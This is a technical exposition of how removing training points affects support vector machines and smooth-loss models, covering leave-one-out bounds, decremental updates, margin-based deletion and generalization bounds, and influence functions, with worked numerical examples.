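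Vapnik's bound is the simplest bound on the leave-one-out error rate. A point with a zero coefficient has a score of at least 1, and removing it does not change the machine, so the refitted machine still classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can therefore be leave-one-out errors, and the error rate is at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. With 800 support vectors among 10,000 points, it is at most 8%. The bound's weakness is that it counts every support vector as an error, even if removing it hardly changes the machine.

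A finer test asks how far the score of the removed point can fall. Let sᵢ′ be its score after refitting. The left side of the strong convexity inequality above is (αᵢ/n)(sᵢ − sᵢ′), so the score cannot rise. It falls by at most ‖xᵢ‖ times the shift. Hence

0 ≤ sᵢ − sᵢ′ ≤ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ)/(λn).

Only a point whose score is no larger than the right-hand side can become an error. Chapelle and colleagues attribute this inequality, which holds for machines without an intercept, to Jaakkola and Haussler's *Probabilistic Kernel Regression Models* (1999). With a Gaussian kernel, K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1, so for λn = 10 the test flags only points with scores of 0.1 or less. For λn below 1 it flags every point inside the margin, so it improves on Vapnik's count mainly when the penalty is strong.

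Most software fits an intercept, and *Estimating the Generalization Performance of a SVM Efficiently* (Joachims, 1999) extends the test to that case. Its estimate counts the points with 2αᵢR²/(λn) + ξᵢ ≥ 1, where ξᵢ is the hinge loss and R² is an upper bound on K(x, x) − K(x, x′) over all pairs of inputs. One R² covers the loss of the point's own contribution to its score, and the other covers the changes in coefficients needed to keep the two classes in balance. The proof requires at least one coefficient strictly between 0 and 1, which determines the intercept. On average, the estimate is then no lower than the true error of a machine trained on n − 1 points.

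Joachims designed the method for text classification, where one class is often rare, so the error rate alone is not very informative. Counting the flagged points separately in each class also gives estimates of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples found). He reports that the estimates worked well on three text collections and that, for text, replacing the factor of 2 with 1 is a good choice, although his proof for machines with an intercept needs the 2. An empirical comparison, *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, found that for the hinge loss, no measure that was quick to compute chose settings as reliably as k-fold cross-validation, which holds out one block of the data at a time. Joachims's estimate was one of the two next best.

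None of the three tests accounts for how well the other margin points can replace the missing one. Vapnik and Chapelle (2000), in *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines*, account for this with the span of a support vector, the distance Sᵢ defined above. With an intercept, Sᵢ is the distance to the nearest combination of the other margin points whose weights sum to 1. If no point changes group, the score falls by exactly αᵢSᵢ²/(λn). Without an intercept, Sᵢ² for a margin point is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of the margin points' kernel matrix, so one matrix inversion gives the spans of all the margin points.

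| Test | Point i counts as an error if | Intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik | αᵢ > 0 | Allowed | Upper bound |
| Jaakkola and Haussler | sᵢ ≤ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ)/(λn) | None | Upper bound |
| Joachims | sᵢ ≤ 2αᵢR²/(λn) | Allowed | Upper bound, if the intercept is determined |
| Span | sᵢ ≤ αᵢSᵢ²/(λn) | Allowed | Exact if no point changes group, otherwise an estimate |

Chapelle and Vapnik (1999), in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, concede that some points change group in most removals, but say that few support vectors are affected. They tested the span rule on two datasets. The first was 7,291 handwritten digits from postal data, split into 23 training sets of 317, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. The second was a noisy breast-cancer dataset with 100 random splits into 200 training and 77 test examples. They varied the width of the Gaussian kernel on the digits and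 C on the cancer data. In both cases the predicted error followed the test error almost exactly and was lowest at the right parameter value. Computing the spans took about as long as training. The span rule's predictions were much better than those of the upper bounds, but these results are averages over many points and do not guarantee the prediction for any one point.

### Removing a point exactly

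The span rule fails when a point changes group, and the decremental algorithm of Cauwenberghs and Poggio handles this by pausing at each such change. It gradually lowers the unwanted point's coefficient to zero while keeping the optimality conditions true for all the other points. Once the coefficient reaches zero, removing the point has no effect, and the solution is exact for the retained set.

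Let c be the point to remove and M the set of other points on the margin boundary. Let Q be the matrix with entries yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). The steps for a machine without an intercept are as follows.

1. If α_c is already zero, delete the point and stop.
2. Solve Σⱼ Qᵢⱼβⱼ = Q_ic for all i in M, with j running over M. If α_c falls by a small amount δ, raising each αⱼ in M by δβⱼ keeps every score in M at exactly 1.
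3. Work out how fast the scores of all other points change as α_c falls. The score of c itself falls at the rate S_c²/(λn).
4. Find the largest δ before something has to change. Either α_c reaches 0, or a coefficient in M reaches 0 or 1, or the score of a point outside M reaches 1.
5. Take that step. A point in M whose coefficient has reached 0 joins the points with scores above 1, and one whose coefficient has reached 1 joins those below. A point whose score has reached 1 enters M. Repeat from step 2 until α_c is zero.

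An intercept adds one row and one column to the linear system, which keep Σ αᵢyᵢ at zero. Solving the system from scratch at each step would be slow, so Cauwenberghs and Poggio store the inverse matrix and update it whenever a point enters or leaves M. The number of operations per update and the memory required are both proportional to the square of the size of M. They report that the method finds the same solutions as standard solvers, at comparable speeds, on datasets of up to several thousand points.

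For the leave-one-out error, the algorithm can often stop early. Since S_c² is never negative, the score of c can only fall as its coefficient falls, so once the score drops below zero, the point is certain to be an error. A point that the full machine already misclassifies needs no computation. Cauwenberghs and Poggio also observe that the earlier estimate of Opper and Winther, which agrees with the span rule for hard-margin machines without an intercept, amounts to extending the first straight segment of this path to the end. They found this estimate satisfactory in most cases but not all.

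Lee (2020), in *Assessment of Case Influence in Support Vector Machine*, describes a closely related path that lowers the weight ω on one point's hinge loss from 1 to 0, rather than lowering the coefficient. The solution is piecewise linear in ω, and an algorithm can follow it from one breakpoint to the next. Lee uses the paths to rank training cases by influence, for instance when looking for mislabelled handwritten digits.

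The weight and the coefficient are equal for a point inside the margin, but not for a point on the boundary. In the three-point example, the point at −1 has a coefficient of 0.5. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.5 has no effect, because the weight only caps the coefficient. Below 0.5, the solution falls linearly with the weight, w = 0.5 + ω, reaching 0.5 when the point is removed. Lee proves that the rate of change at full weight is zero for every point with a score of 1 or more. An estimate based on that rate would therefore be zero for the point at −1, although removing it has the largest effect of the three.

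### What an intercept changes

The bound αᵢ‖xᵢ‖/(λn) fails for a machine with an unpenalised intercept b, because shifting all inputs by the same vector changes b but not w. A shift can therefore put any point at the origin, where ‖xᵢ‖ = 0 and the bound implies that removing the point changes nothing. For example, with λn = 1, a point at 0 labelled −1 and a point at 2 labelled +1 give w = 1 and b = −1. Removing the point at 0 leaves a single class, so w becomes 0. The relevant distance is from xᵢ to a weighted average of margin points, which Vapnik and Chapelle show never exceeds the diameter of the smallest sphere around the support vectors.

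The intercept can move much further than w. Suppose 100 points at x = 1 have the label +1, 100 points at x = −1 have the label −1, and C = 0.001. With a penalty this strong, all 200 points lie inside the margin with coefficients of 1, and w = 0.2. Any b between −0.8 and 0.8 is then optimal, because changing b lowers the total loss of one class by as much as it raises that of the other. Suppose the solver returns b = 0, which classifies every point correctly. Removing one positive point leaves more negative points than positive ones, which pulls b down to −0.802. Although w changes by only 0.002, the output at x = 1 is now −0.604, and the machine labels all 200 original points −1. Removing a negative point would move b to +0.802 and label them all +1. Whatever b the solver returned at first, one of the two removals moves it by at least 0.8.

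Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability bound would allow the outputs to change by only 0.001 here, so it cannot be applied unchanged to machines with a free intercept. The bound holds again if the intercept is penalised, for example by adding a constant feature of 1 to every input. Removing one positive point then moves w from 0.2 to 0.199 and b from 0 to −0.001.

Joachims calls a solution unstable when no coefficient lies strictly between 0 and 1, and considers such solutions highly unlikely in practice. The example shows that they are easy to produce with balanced classes and a strong penalty. Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999) state in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy* that these solutions always have w = 0, but w = 0.2 in the example. Their proof assumes that the same pattern of coefficients stays optimal for every value of C. In the example, that assumption fails once C exceeds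 0.005 and the points reach the margin boundary.

Their results about solutions with w = 0 are unaffected. A machine with w = 0 ignores its inputs and assigns everything to one class. Rifkin and colleagues prove that adding a single well-chosen point can bring any training set to this state, whatever the value of C. It follows that removing one point can turn a constant rule into a working classifier. The point usually has to be an extreme outlier. If the smaller class has k points, and the larger class lies entirely on one side of a hyperplane through the smaller class's centre, at a distance of at least d, then the added point must lie at least (k − 1)d away on the other side, which is 99d when k = 100.

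### Harmless points that become support vectors

A point with a zero coefficient in the present solution can become a support vector after other points are removed. In the three-point example, the point at x = 2 starts with a score of 2 and a coefficient of 0. Removing the point at −1 lowers w to 0.5 and the score of x = 2 to exactly 1. If the point at 0.5 is then removed, the decremental algorithm raises the coefficient of x = 2 from 0 to 0.25, which holds w at 0.5. The point at x = 2 is now the only support vector, and removing it would reduce w to zero.

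For this reason, it is unsafe to keep only the support vectors. The stored model would still make the same predictions, but it could not handle later removals exactly, because the replacement points would be missing. Cauwenberghs and Poggio note that training on new data together with only the old support vectors also gives approximate results. As a compromise for large datasets, they suggest also keeping the points whose scores exceed 1 by less than some threshold t. A larger t uses more memory and lowers the chance of missing a future support vector, but does not reduce that chance to zero. Guaranteeing the effect of a deletion therefore requires retaining every point or finding a separate bound on how far the scores can move.

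### How many support vectors are there?

The value of all these results depends on how many coefficients are zero. A short calculation gives a lower limit on the number of support vectors for any dataset. Taking the inner product of w_S with the formula for λw_S gives λ‖w_S‖² = (1/n) Σ αᵢsᵢ. For every point, αᵢsᵢ = αᵢ − ξᵢ, because a positive loss ξᵢ = 1 − sᵢ occurs only with a coefficient of 1. Therefore

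(1/n) Σ αᵢ = λ‖w_S‖² + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ.

No coefficient exceeds 1, so the fraction of support vectors is at least the average coefficient, which is at least the average hinge loss on the training set. When the classes overlap, this loss cannot go to zero without overfitting, and the number of support vectors must grow in proportion to n.

Steinwart first proved that the fraction of support vectors is asymptotically at least the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the population. He conjectured that the correct value was twice that. His sequel, *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines—Some Asymptotically Sharp Bounds*, proved that the fraction converges to exactly twice the Bayes risk for the hinge loss and a Gaussian kernel. The result holds when λ shrinks to zero slowly enough, the inputs have a density, and the labels are noisy in some region without both classes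 being equally likely there.

The factor of two comes from the hinge loss. As n grows, the outputs approach +1 or −1 according to the more likely label. A point with the less likely label then has a score near −1 and a loss near 2, while the other points have losses near zero, so the average loss tends to twice the error rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, about 20% of the training points become support vectors. Vapnik's bound on the leave-one-out error then stays near 20% however much data there is, although the true error approaches 10%.

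Other losses give less sparse solutions. For the squared hinge loss, Steinwart shows that the fraction of support vectors tends to the probability that an input falls in the region where labels have any noise. This region can be the whole input space even when the Bayes risk is tiny, as with two Gaussian classes that barely overlap. For the squared loss, the fraction tends to 1. Without label noise, the fraction for a hinge-loss machine with no intercept tends to zero, which is the case behind the usual claim that support vector machines are sparse.

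These limits hold the input dimension fixed while n grows. When the dimension is much larger than n, every point can be a support vector even in clean data. Random vectors in very high dimension are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the extreme case of exactly perpendicular inputs is easy to solve. Without an intercept, the score of each point then depends only on its own coefficient, sᵢ = αᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/(λn), and the optimality conditions give

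αᵢ = min{1, λn/‖xᵢ‖²},

which is never zero. A Gaussian kernel with a very narrow width has nearly the same effect in any dimension, because K(x, x′) is close to zero for any two distinct points. Vapnik's bound is then 100%. The Jaakkola–Haussler test flags every point too, and rightly so. Once a point has gone, no other point tells the machine anything about it, and its score falls to exactly zero.

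## What does the margin say about the effect of a removal?

The dual coefficients give each training point its own bound, whereas the margin is a single number for the whole machine. People often take a large margin as a sign that the machine is stable, but whether they are right depends on which margin they mean and which dataset they measure it on.

### Three quantities called margin

The classifier's margin γ predicts how much noise the training inputs can tolerate, since no training point changes sides until it has moved by at least γ. Buhot and Gordon (1998), in *Learning properties of Support Vector Machines*, calculated this effect for a linear machine trained on Gaussian inputs. If Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation Δ is added to those inputs after training, the fraction misclassified scales roughly as exp(−γ²/2Δ²). This calculation moves the points and keeps the classifier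 fixed, whereas removing a training point can change the classifier but leaves the remaining points where they are.

The second quantity is the score of a single training point. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, rescale w to length 1 and call the result the margin on that point. Buhot and Gordon call it the point's "stability", which is unrelated to uniform stability. The score helps predict whether removing the point will change the solution, since removing a point with a score above 1 leaves the solution unchanged.

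The third is the distance from a test point to the boundary, |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. It gives no information about how far the solution will move, but it can show that a given movement is too small to flip the label. A removal shift of at most d changes the output at x by at most d‖x‖. Dividing by ‖w_S‖‖x‖ shows that the label is safe whenever

(distance from x to the boundary)/‖x‖ > d/‖w_S‖.

The left side is the sine of the angle between x and the hyperplane. A longer test vector must be proportionally farther from the hyperplane to be safe, because a small rotation moves the boundary more at points farther from the origin.

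### The geometry of a removal

A hard-margin machine without an intercept has one constraint, ⟨w, yᵢxᵢ⟩ ≥ 1, for each training example, where yᵢxᵢ is the input multiplied by its label. The parameter vectors that satisfy a constraint form a half-space. The feasible region is the intersection of these half-spaces, and the solution w_S is its point nearest the origin.

Removing training points drops some of the half-spaces, so the region grows or stays the same. The new nearest point w_R is therefore at least as close to the origin as w_S was. Since the margin is 1/‖w‖, a removal never shrinks it.

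The old solution w_S still lies in the larger region. That region is convex, so it contains the whole segment from w_R to w_S. Moving along this segment from w_R cannot at first bring us closer to the origin, because w_R is already the nearest point. In symbols, ⟨w_R, w_S − w_R⟩ ≥ 0. Now expand the square:

‖w_S‖² = ‖w_R‖² + ‖w_S − w_R‖² + 2⟨w_R, w_S − w_R⟩.

Dropping the last term, which is never negative, gives

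‖w_S − w_R‖² ≤ ‖w_S‖² − ‖w_R‖² = 1/γ_S² − 1/γ_R²,

where γ_S is the margin before the removal and γ_R the margin after it. Heinzler and colleagues prove the inequality this way for kernel machines, in an appendix to their paper on deletion.

In one example, the three training points, each multiplied by its label, are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The constraint from (1, 1) requires the two weights to sum to at least 1. The shortest weight vector that meets this constraint is (½, ½), which also satisfies the other two.

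| Removed | New solution | New margin | Bound on shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (½, ½) | 1.41 | | |
| (3, 1) | (½, ½) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (½, ½) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (½, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Removing (3, 1) has no effect because its score is 2. Removing (2, 0) also has no effect, even though its score of exactly 1 puts it on the margin boundary, because the solution is ½ times (1, 1) and the dual coefficient of (2, 0) is therefore zero. Removing (1, 1) makes (2, 0) the only support vector.

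Removing (1, 1) attains the bound exactly, so no tighter inequality in terms of the two margins is possible. Removing (2, 0) as well raises the bound but reduces the actual shift. The derivation dropped the term 2Σ αⱼ′(sⱼ − 1), which accounts for the difference. Here αⱼ′ is a retained point's dual coefficient after the removal and sⱼ is its score before. The term is zero when all the new support vectors were already on the old margin boundary, as (2, 0) was. In the last row the new support vector is (3, 1), with an old score of 2 and a new coefficient of 0.1, so the term is 0.2 and the squared shift is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

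In the same example, removing (1, 1) gives d/‖w_S‖ = 0.71, the sine of 45°. The test-point certificate therefore guarantees that the label stays the same for every test point within 45° of the line through w_S, which is half of all directions. The label actually flips for a quarter of all directions, including that of the test point (−1, 4). Before the removal, this point has an output of 1.5 and lies 2.12 from the boundary, well beyond the margin of 1.41. Afterwards its output is −0.5. A test point outside the margin can therefore change label, even though removing a training point outside the margin would leave the model unchanged.

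The inequality still holds with an unpenalised intercept b, because the set of vectors w for which some b satisfies all the constraints is still convex, still grows after a removal, and still has the trained w as its nearest point to the origin. But the inequality limits only the movement of w, so a certificate for a test point also needs a limit on the movement of b.

### Predicting the shift before refitting

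The inequality uses the margin after the removal, which we learn only by refitting, and by then we can measure the shift directly. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, supply a bound that needs only the trained machine. They use the dual problem to show that, for any removed set U,

‖w_S‖² − ‖w_R‖² ≤ ‖Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over U and the αᵢ are the dual coefficients before the removal. Together with the shift inequality, this bounds the shift for a single point by αᵢ‖xᵢ‖. The soft-margin bound has the same form.

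There is a lower limit too. If refitting leaves the removed point with a hinge loss of h, its score has fallen from at least 1 to 1 − h, and the weights must have moved by at least h/‖xᵢ‖. For a single removal the four quantities line up as

h/‖xᵢ‖ ≤ shift ≤ √(1/γ_S² − 1/γ_R²) ≤ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖.

For the point (1, 1) they are 0.35, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

The dual coefficients of a hard-margin machine sum to ‖w_S‖², which is 1/γ_S². If no input is longer than r, the weight vector therefore shifts by at most r/(γ_S²n) on average over all n single removals. With r = 1, γ_S = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the average shift is at most 0.01, while the weight vector has length 10. So a large margin on the full training set keeps the shift from a typical removal small.

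Adding data does not necessarily reduce the effect of the worst removal. We could add a million copies of (3, 1) to the example, and removing (1, 1) would still move the solution by ½. The bound L/(λn) for penalised losses shrinks as the training set grows, but the solution of a hard-margin machine can depend on a single constraint however many others there are.

### Why a large retained margin leaves more room

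Someone who wants to guarantee a deletion looks at the problem from the other end. The retained set is known, and the guarantee has to cover every set of points that could have been there as well. Heinzler and colleagues handle this with the population margin γ, the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves on all the points the population can produce. Whatever the removed points were, the full training set had a margin of at least γ. The shift is therefore at most

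√(1/γ² − 1/γ_R²).

This is the quantity from which they set the noise that hides a deletion.

The retained margin γ_R enters with a minus sign, so the bound grows as γ_R grows. If the retained data have the same margin as the population, no possible removal would have changed the solution. If they have a much larger margin, they contain none of the difficult points near the boundary, some of which may have been in the removed set.

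| Retained margin divided by population margin | Bound, as a share of 1/γ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 14% |
| 1.1 | 42% |
| 2 | 87% |

The share 1/γ is the worst case over all retained sets when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Because of the square root, the bound falls slowly as the retained margin approaches the population margin. When the retained margin is 1% larger than the population margin, the bound is still a seventh of the worst case.

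This is consistent with the result for averages. That result fixes the full training set and covers the removal of points in it, so a large γ_S limits the effect. The bound here fixes the retained set and leaves the removed points unspecified, so a large γ_R means that the removal could have changed the model more. Using "the margin" as evidence of stability therefore requires specifying whether it is γ_S or γ_R.

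### Testing the assumptions

The derivation requires data that a hyperplane can separate. A single mislabelled point can make the full training set inseparable, and then there is no original hard-margin solution to compare with the one after removal. This limits the derivation's use for deletion, where the points to be removed may be the mislabelled ones.

The formula also fails if we simply put 1/‖w‖ from a soft-margin machine into it. In the earlier example with λ = 2 and ten points at x = 1, removing the one point labelled −1 raises w from 0.4 to 0.45, so ‖w_S‖² − ‖w_R‖² is negative and cannot bound anything. For soft margins the quadratic growth inequality does the same job, with the excess of the retained objective at the old solution in place of the fall in ‖w‖²:

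‖w_S − w_R‖² ≤ (2/λ)[F_R(w_S) − F_R(w_R)].

Here the bracket is 0.0025, which gives the shift of 0.05 exactly. No margin appears in it.

A harder problem is that nobody observes the population margin, γ. Heinzler and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to set a conservative lower bound on γ, or estimating it from the available data or a public dataset. A value that is too low makes the bound on the effect of a removal larger than necessary, while one that is too high makes that bound invalid. Estimating γ from data is less safe because any sample leaves out some of the points that the population can produce. The sample's margin is therefore at least γ, so the estimate, if wrong, will be too high.

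Heinzler and colleagues treated the margin of a full dataset as the population margin and compared it with the margins of random fractions of that dataset. They used wine quality ratings, Californian census incomes and handwritten digits. The ratio of the bound to the worst case fell as the fraction grew. Because the full dataset stands in for the population, this ratio must reach zero when the fraction reaches one, whatever the true population margin is. The experiments therefore illustrate how quickly a subset's margin approaches that of the full dataset, but they don't show how far either margin is from the population's.

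The population margin may also be zero. Buhot and Gordon studied Gaussian inputs labelled without error by a fixed hyperplane, so every sample is separable. With many training points per dimension, the typical margin is about 0.57 divided by the number of points per dimension. Doubling the data halves the margin, because new points keep landing closer to the boundary. The population margin is therefore zero, and the bound is infinite. A Gaussian kernel separates any finite set of distinct points, but the population margin is still zero if the two classes come arbitrarily close to each other.

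Finally, the population bound is the same for one removed point as for a thousand. This is useful for large deletions, because the bound never exceeds 1/γ, but it may be far too pessimistic for a single deletion. The bound of Raginsky and Recht depends on which points are removed and how many, but it also requires the dual coefficients of the full training set, which cannot be used in a guarantee that may depend only on the retained data.

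### How many removals can cause an error?

The margin bounds how far the weights move, and it also limits how many single removals can lead the refitted machine to misclassify the removed point. Raginsky and Recht show that the hinge loss at a removed point after refitting is at most αᵢr². The coefficients αᵢ sum to 1/γ_S², so these losses sum to at most r²/γ_S² over all n single removals. Each misclassified point contributes a loss of at least 1, so at most r²/γ_S² of the n points can be leave-one-out errors. This holds for any separable dataset, with no assumption about where the data came from.

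Raginsky and Recht trace the result to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. If the data are a random sample, averaging the result over samples gives a bound on test error. The expected error of a machine trained on n − 1 points is at most the average of r²/(γ_S²n). For example, if r/γ_S is always 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%.

An average does not rule out an occasional very bad training set. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, count sets of removed points instead of single ones. Scale the inputs so that none is longer than 1. Call a set of q points a bad deletion set if the machine trained on the remaining points misclassifies all q of them, with a score of zero counting as an error, and if its weight vector satisfies ‖w‖² ≤ k. Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that there are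 at most

exp(8k + 2q)

bad deletion sets of size q. The size of the dataset does not appear. With k = 4 and q = 10 the limit is about 4 × 10²², while there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten points from 10,000. With a million points there are far more ways to choose ten, and the limit is the same.

The proof uses entropy to limit the number of bad deletion sets. Suppose we pick one of these sets uniformly at random and record, for each point in turn, whether the set contains it. The entropy of these answers, which measures the average information in them, equals the logarithm of the number of sets, so an upper limit on the entropy also limits the number of sets.

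Each bad deletion set has its own solution. If one set contains a point and another does not, that point scores at most 0 under the first solution and at least 1 under the second, so the two solutions differ. Let t be the average squared distance of the solutions from their mean w̄. Averaging the formula that writes each solution as a weighted sum of training points gives the identity

t = Σ ᾱᵢ(1 − ⟨w̄, yᵢxᵢ⟩),

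where ᾱᵢ is the average dual coefficient of point i. These averages sum to at most k. If the solutions are spread out, some point must therefore combine a substantial coefficient with a mean score below 1. Let p be the probability that the chosen set contains a given point, and let g be the drop in that point's average score when it does, which is at least 1. The identity guarantees a point with pg ≥ t/k.

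We ask about that point. The answer splits the solutions into two groups whose means are at least g apart, which lowers the average remaining spread by at least p(1 − p)g². Hanneke and Kontorovich show that the information in the answer is at most four times the resulting fall in the function t log(e²k/t). This function never exceeds 2k, so all such questions together yield at most 8k. If the chosen set contains some point with probability above one half, we ask about that point first and bound the information in the answer by 2p instead. The probabilities sum to q, so these answers contribute at most the remaining 2q.

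Perpendicular inputs show that the exponent must grow with both k and q. If we delete any q of k + q perpendicular unit vectors, the solution is the sum of the remaining k, its squared length is k, and every deleted vector has a score of zero. Every set of size q is therefore bad. When k = q = 10, there are 184,756 such sets, while the theorem's bound is e¹⁰⁰. The bound therefore has the right form, but its constants are larger than this example requires.

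### From counting deletions to test error

Suppose we train on n points and hold out ℓ more. If the machine's true error rate is a, it misclassifies all ℓ held-out points with probability a^ℓ. The points arrive in random order, so any ℓ of the n + ℓ points were equally likely to be the held-out ones. The average of a^ℓ is therefore at most the number of bad deletion sets divided by the number of ways to choose ℓ points, which gives

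exp(8k + 2ℓ)(ℓ/n)^ℓ.

Choosing ℓ close to 8k + log(1/δ) makes an error rate above e³ℓ/n improbable, with a probability of at most δ. Two details remain. Test points longer than every training point need a separate argument, but they are rare. And k is not known in advance, so Hanneke and Kontorovich apply the argument to every whole number k and divide δ among them. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a machine that separates its training data has an error rate of at most

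648 (r²/γ² + log(1/δ))/n,

where r and γ are the largest input length and the margin measured on the training set. The theorem covers machines without an intercept.

The rate is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. For r/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below 1 only at about 67,000 examples and reaches 0.1 at about 667,000.

Earlier bounds had extra logarithms. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first in 1999. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) and work by Larsen and Schalburg later tightened it. The table omits constants and the log(1/δ) term.

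| Bound | Covers | Factor multiplying r²/(γ²n) | Its value for r/γ = 10, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | Every hyperplane with margin γ | (log n)² | 191 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | Every hyperplane with margin γ | log n | 13.8 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | Every hyperplane with margin γ | log(eγ²n/r²) | 10.2 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026 | The hard-margin machine | 1 | 1 |

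The first three rows bound the error of every hyperplane that separates the training data with margin γ, whatever method produced it. Grønlund and colleagues proved that a bound this broad cannot avoid a logarithm, because for some populations some of those hyperplanes have the larger error. The hard-margin machine always returns one specific hyperplane, and the count of deletion sets uses that fact. The broader bounds still hold when some training points fall short of the margin, but they then add the fraction that do and a further term that grows with that fraction. The 2026 theorem applies only to data that a hyperplane can separate.

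Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, had already announced a bound of (4/n)(6r²/γ² + log(e/δ)), which has no logarithm in n and much better constants. Its proof relies on the false claim that at most r²/γ² training points change the solution when removed. With positive examples at (1, ½) and (1, −½) and a negative one at (−1, 0), the margin is 1 and r² is 1.25, so the claim allows only one such point, but removing either positive example tilts the boundary. The ratio r²/γ² limits the number of removals that cause an error, and a removal can change the solution without causing one. The 2026 proof does not use the claim. The smaller constants may still be correct, but the 2020 proof does not establish them.

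Even a sharp margin bound can be too large to be informative. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) gives a bound that replaces r²/γ² with the number of dimensions D. The argument again uses removals, since some set of D + 1 training points determines the machine and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. In Buhot and Gordon's Gaussian problem, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so r²/(γ²n) grows as data accumulate. At 20 points per dimension it is about 62, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1. By comparison, D/n is 0.05 and the typical error is about 0.025.

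## What does curvature say about the effect of a removal?

Under the hinge loss, a few points on the margin boundary can determine the solution. Smooth losses have no such boundary, so every training point affects the parameters. How far the parameters move after a removal depends on the curvature of the retained data's objective around its minimum, which the Hessian describes. For ridge regression, the Hessian can be used to calculate the new solution exactly.

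### Ridge regression

The closed-form solution of ridge regression is w_S = G⁻¹b, where b is the sum of the vectors yⱼxⱼ, and G, the sum of the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ plus λnI, is n times the Hessian of F_S. Removing point i subtracts xᵢxᵢᵀ from G and yᵢxᵢ from b, so the new solution satisfies

(G − xᵢxᵢᵀ)w_R = b − yᵢxᵢ.

Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨w_S, xᵢ⟩ be the point's residual before the removal. Applying the new matrix to the old solution gives b − ⟨w_S, xᵢ⟩xᵢ, which differs from the right-hand side above by eᵢxᵢ. Subtracting the two equations leaves

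(G − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w_S − w_R) = eᵢxᵢ.

The matrix on the left turns the vector G⁻¹xᵢ into (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ. Therefore

w_S − w_R = eᵢG⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The number hᵢ is the leverage of the point. If we raise the label yᵢ by 1 and refit, the prediction at xᵢ rises by hᵢ. The penalty keeps every leverage below 1. The leverages of all n points sum to at most d, the number of parameters, so their average is at most d/n.

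Taking the inner product with xᵢ shows that the residual grows from eᵢ to eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) when the point is removed. A point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, so it can have a small residual while it is in the training set. For example, removal increases a residual of 0.2 to 2 if the point's leverage is 0.9, but increases a residual of 1 to only about 1.05 if the leverage is 0.05. Ranking these two points by their training residuals would therefore reverse their order by residual after removal.

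The influence function estimates the shift from the full-data fit alone. Suppose we lower the weight on point i gradually from 1 to 1 − t. The derivation above still works with txᵢxᵢᵀ in place of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the solution moves by

teᵢG⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − thᵢ).

As the point's weight falls, the fitted parameters initially move at the rate eᵢG⁻¹xᵢ. The influence function keeps this initial rate until t = 1, so it omits the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). The true movement speeds up because the point's own loss contributes less curvature as its weight falls.

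A Newton step replaces a function by its quadratic approximation at the current point and moves to the minimiser of that approximation. A Newton step on the retained objective F_R, starting from w_S, uses the matrix G − xᵢxᵢᵀ instead of G. With the squared loss, F_R is quadratic, so a single step reaches w_R exactly.

| Leverage | Influence estimate, as a share of the true shift | Residual after removal, if it was 1 before | Influence estimate of that residual |
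|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.053 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 1.9 |

For example, suppose λn = 1 and the training set has eight points at x = 1 with label 1 and one point at x = 3 with label 0. Then G = 1 + 8 + 9 = 18, and the point at x = 3 has leverage 9/18 = 0.5. Removing it moves w from 0.444 to 0.889. The influence function predicts that w moves to 0.667, which is half the actual change.

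### The same calculation for any smooth loss

For a general smooth loss there is no linear system to solve, but a very similar formula holds. The gradient of F_R is zero at w_R and −(1/n)∇ℓ(w_S, z) at w_S, where z is the removed point. The change in a gradient between two positions equals the average Hessian on the segment between them, times the displacement. Writing H̄ for the average of ∇²F_R on the segment from w_R to w_S, we get

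w_R − w_S = (1/n) H̄⁻¹∇ℓ(w_S, z).

This identity is exact. The effect of a removal depends on the size of the removed point's gradient and on the curvature of the retained objective in that gradient's direction. If the gradient has length g and points along an eigenvector of H̄ with eigenvalue μ, the solution moves by g/(nμ). With n = 1,000 and g = 1, it moves by 0.001 if μ = 1 and by 1 if μ = 0.001.

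Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to the removal. They tested its effect on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. The full formula rates many training images of 7s as harmful for recognising a test image of a 7, but without the Hessian it rates all of them as helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images have a negative inner product.

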